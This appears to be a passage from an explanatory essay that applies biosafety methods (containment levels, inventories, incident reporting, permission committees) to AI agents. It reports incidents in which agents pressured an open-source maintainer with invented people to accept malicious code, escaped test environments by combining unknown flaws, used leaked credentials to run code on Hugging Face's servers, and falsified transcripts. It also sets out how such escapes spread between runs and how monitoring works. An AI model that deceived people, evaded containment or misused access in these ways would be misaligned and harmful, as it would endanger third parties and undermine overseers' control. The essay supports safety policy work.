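In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The attempt resembled the one on XZ Utils, except that no person had planned it. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

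Nine runs out of 43 is 21 per cent, but that isn't the chance that Mythos 5 will misbehave in a new run. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used the public messages and accounts it left. The instructions in some runs also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but agents went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions too. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents, in their reasoning, treated the targets as part of a simulation.

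### Risk without a misuser

Dual-use review, like the earlier formula for copied software, considers only harm from people who might misuse a result. Nobody tried to in either of these incidents, so the formula would put the expected harm at zero. A separate estimate is needed for accidents:

expected accidental harm = n × p × h

Here n is the number of runs, p is the chance that a run causes harm outside its task, and h is the average harm when it does. This works if the runs are independent. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of their test environment. On average, one will get out. But if the first to find a way out can share it with all the others, there is a 63 per cent chance that all 1,000 will escape, and the average number of escapes rises to 632.

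Biosafety officers already deal with this kind of risk, because a single escaped microbe can multiply. They also don't need to identify an enemy before taking precautions. Their methods therefore seem a better starting point for software agents than dual-use review, though all of these methods were designed for organisms in a building.

### Containment levels

American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from an open bench for harmless microbes to sealed rooms and air-supplied suits for the deadliest. AI developers have copied the idea of matching precautions to the hazard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it activated "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which included measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons tasks. Those measures guard against misuse, while OpenAI's response to the break-in is closer to containment. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning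 of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools. It also monitors its most capable models during all other work with tools.

A biologist usually knows which organism is in the dish before choosing a containment level, but a developer may learn what a new model can do only by testing it. The first test therefore needs stricter containment than the model's known abilities would justify. Stricter containment can also make a test less realistic, and AISI had opened the internet connection to make its test realistic. A simulated internet would be safer, but the results might underestimate what a model could do on the real one.

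The barriers also fail differently because software agents, unlike microbes, can search for weaknesses. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents still got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. The harm was accidental, but past tests were as poor a guide to the barrier's strength as they would be against a human intruder. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

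Distance gives no protection either. An agent with a network connection can act on a computer in another country within seconds, whereas a microbe that escapes still has to reach a host. A person who has copied the weights can also run the agent at home, where containment rules apply only if that person chooses to follow them.

### Inventories

A developer can keep an inventory of its unreleased models, much as laboratories register listed pathogens. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the break-in, which was useful because OpenAI controlled the copies. For agents, an inventory should also list which ones are running, what they can connect to and which passwords they can use, because weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and most of the danger comes from what the running agent can access.

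Once a model is public, nobody can keep a reliable inventory of its copies. Even when a model is closed, others can copy some of its abilities without taking its weights. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to help train Alibaba's own models. If that is right, Alibaba could have acquired some of Claude's abilities even if every copy of the weights was accounted for. Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained in this way.

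### Incident reports and permission

Incident reporting transfers more easily, because developers don't have to control every copy to learn from each other's failures. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments require developers to disclose incidents.

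We can't calculate an accident rate from the 44 cases, because nobody has counted the runs without an incident. But reports of minor events could have helped in July, when the people who restarted OpenAI's tests did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. The falsified transcripts are a reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them. Reports from victims, such as Hugging Face's disclosure, are another check. They may also be the only reports of accidents with private copies, whose owners have little reason to report them.

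Reporting has to be much faster for software agents than in biology. Agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to their message board on 10 July and were running code on the company's servers the next day. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A biosafety committee can also require permission before work starts. A similar committee could have asked OpenAI and AISI whether their tasks were solvable, whether the agents needed outside connections and who would be watching. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding checks that tasks have a permitted solution. OpenAI is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A committee could not examine tens of thousands of agents one by one, so it would have to approve types of test, with limits on tools,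 connections and running time. As with containment, committee review would not cover someone using a private copy.

Biosafety rules apply directly when an agent controls a physical laboratory. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes "self-driving" laboratories that choose experiments, carry them out and use the results to choose the next ones. He warns that such systems could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. A committee that approved one experiment could not review the next if the system chose it overnight. The committee would need to approve the full range of materials and procedures in advance, and the equipment would have to enforce those limits. The laboratory's walls, stocks and suppliers would still restrict the agent in ways that an agent on a network is not restricted.

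### When the defender needs an open model

Tighter control of capable models could also hinder people responding to an attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on closed models, but the company had to investigate with open-weight models after closed ones blocked its work, CBS News reported. A headline in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* identifies one of the open-weight models as GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the law had confined models of that strength to approved laboratories, Hugging Face would have needed approval before the attack or an exception during it. This one case doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, but a permission scheme for capable agents should include a quick way for victims to get access.
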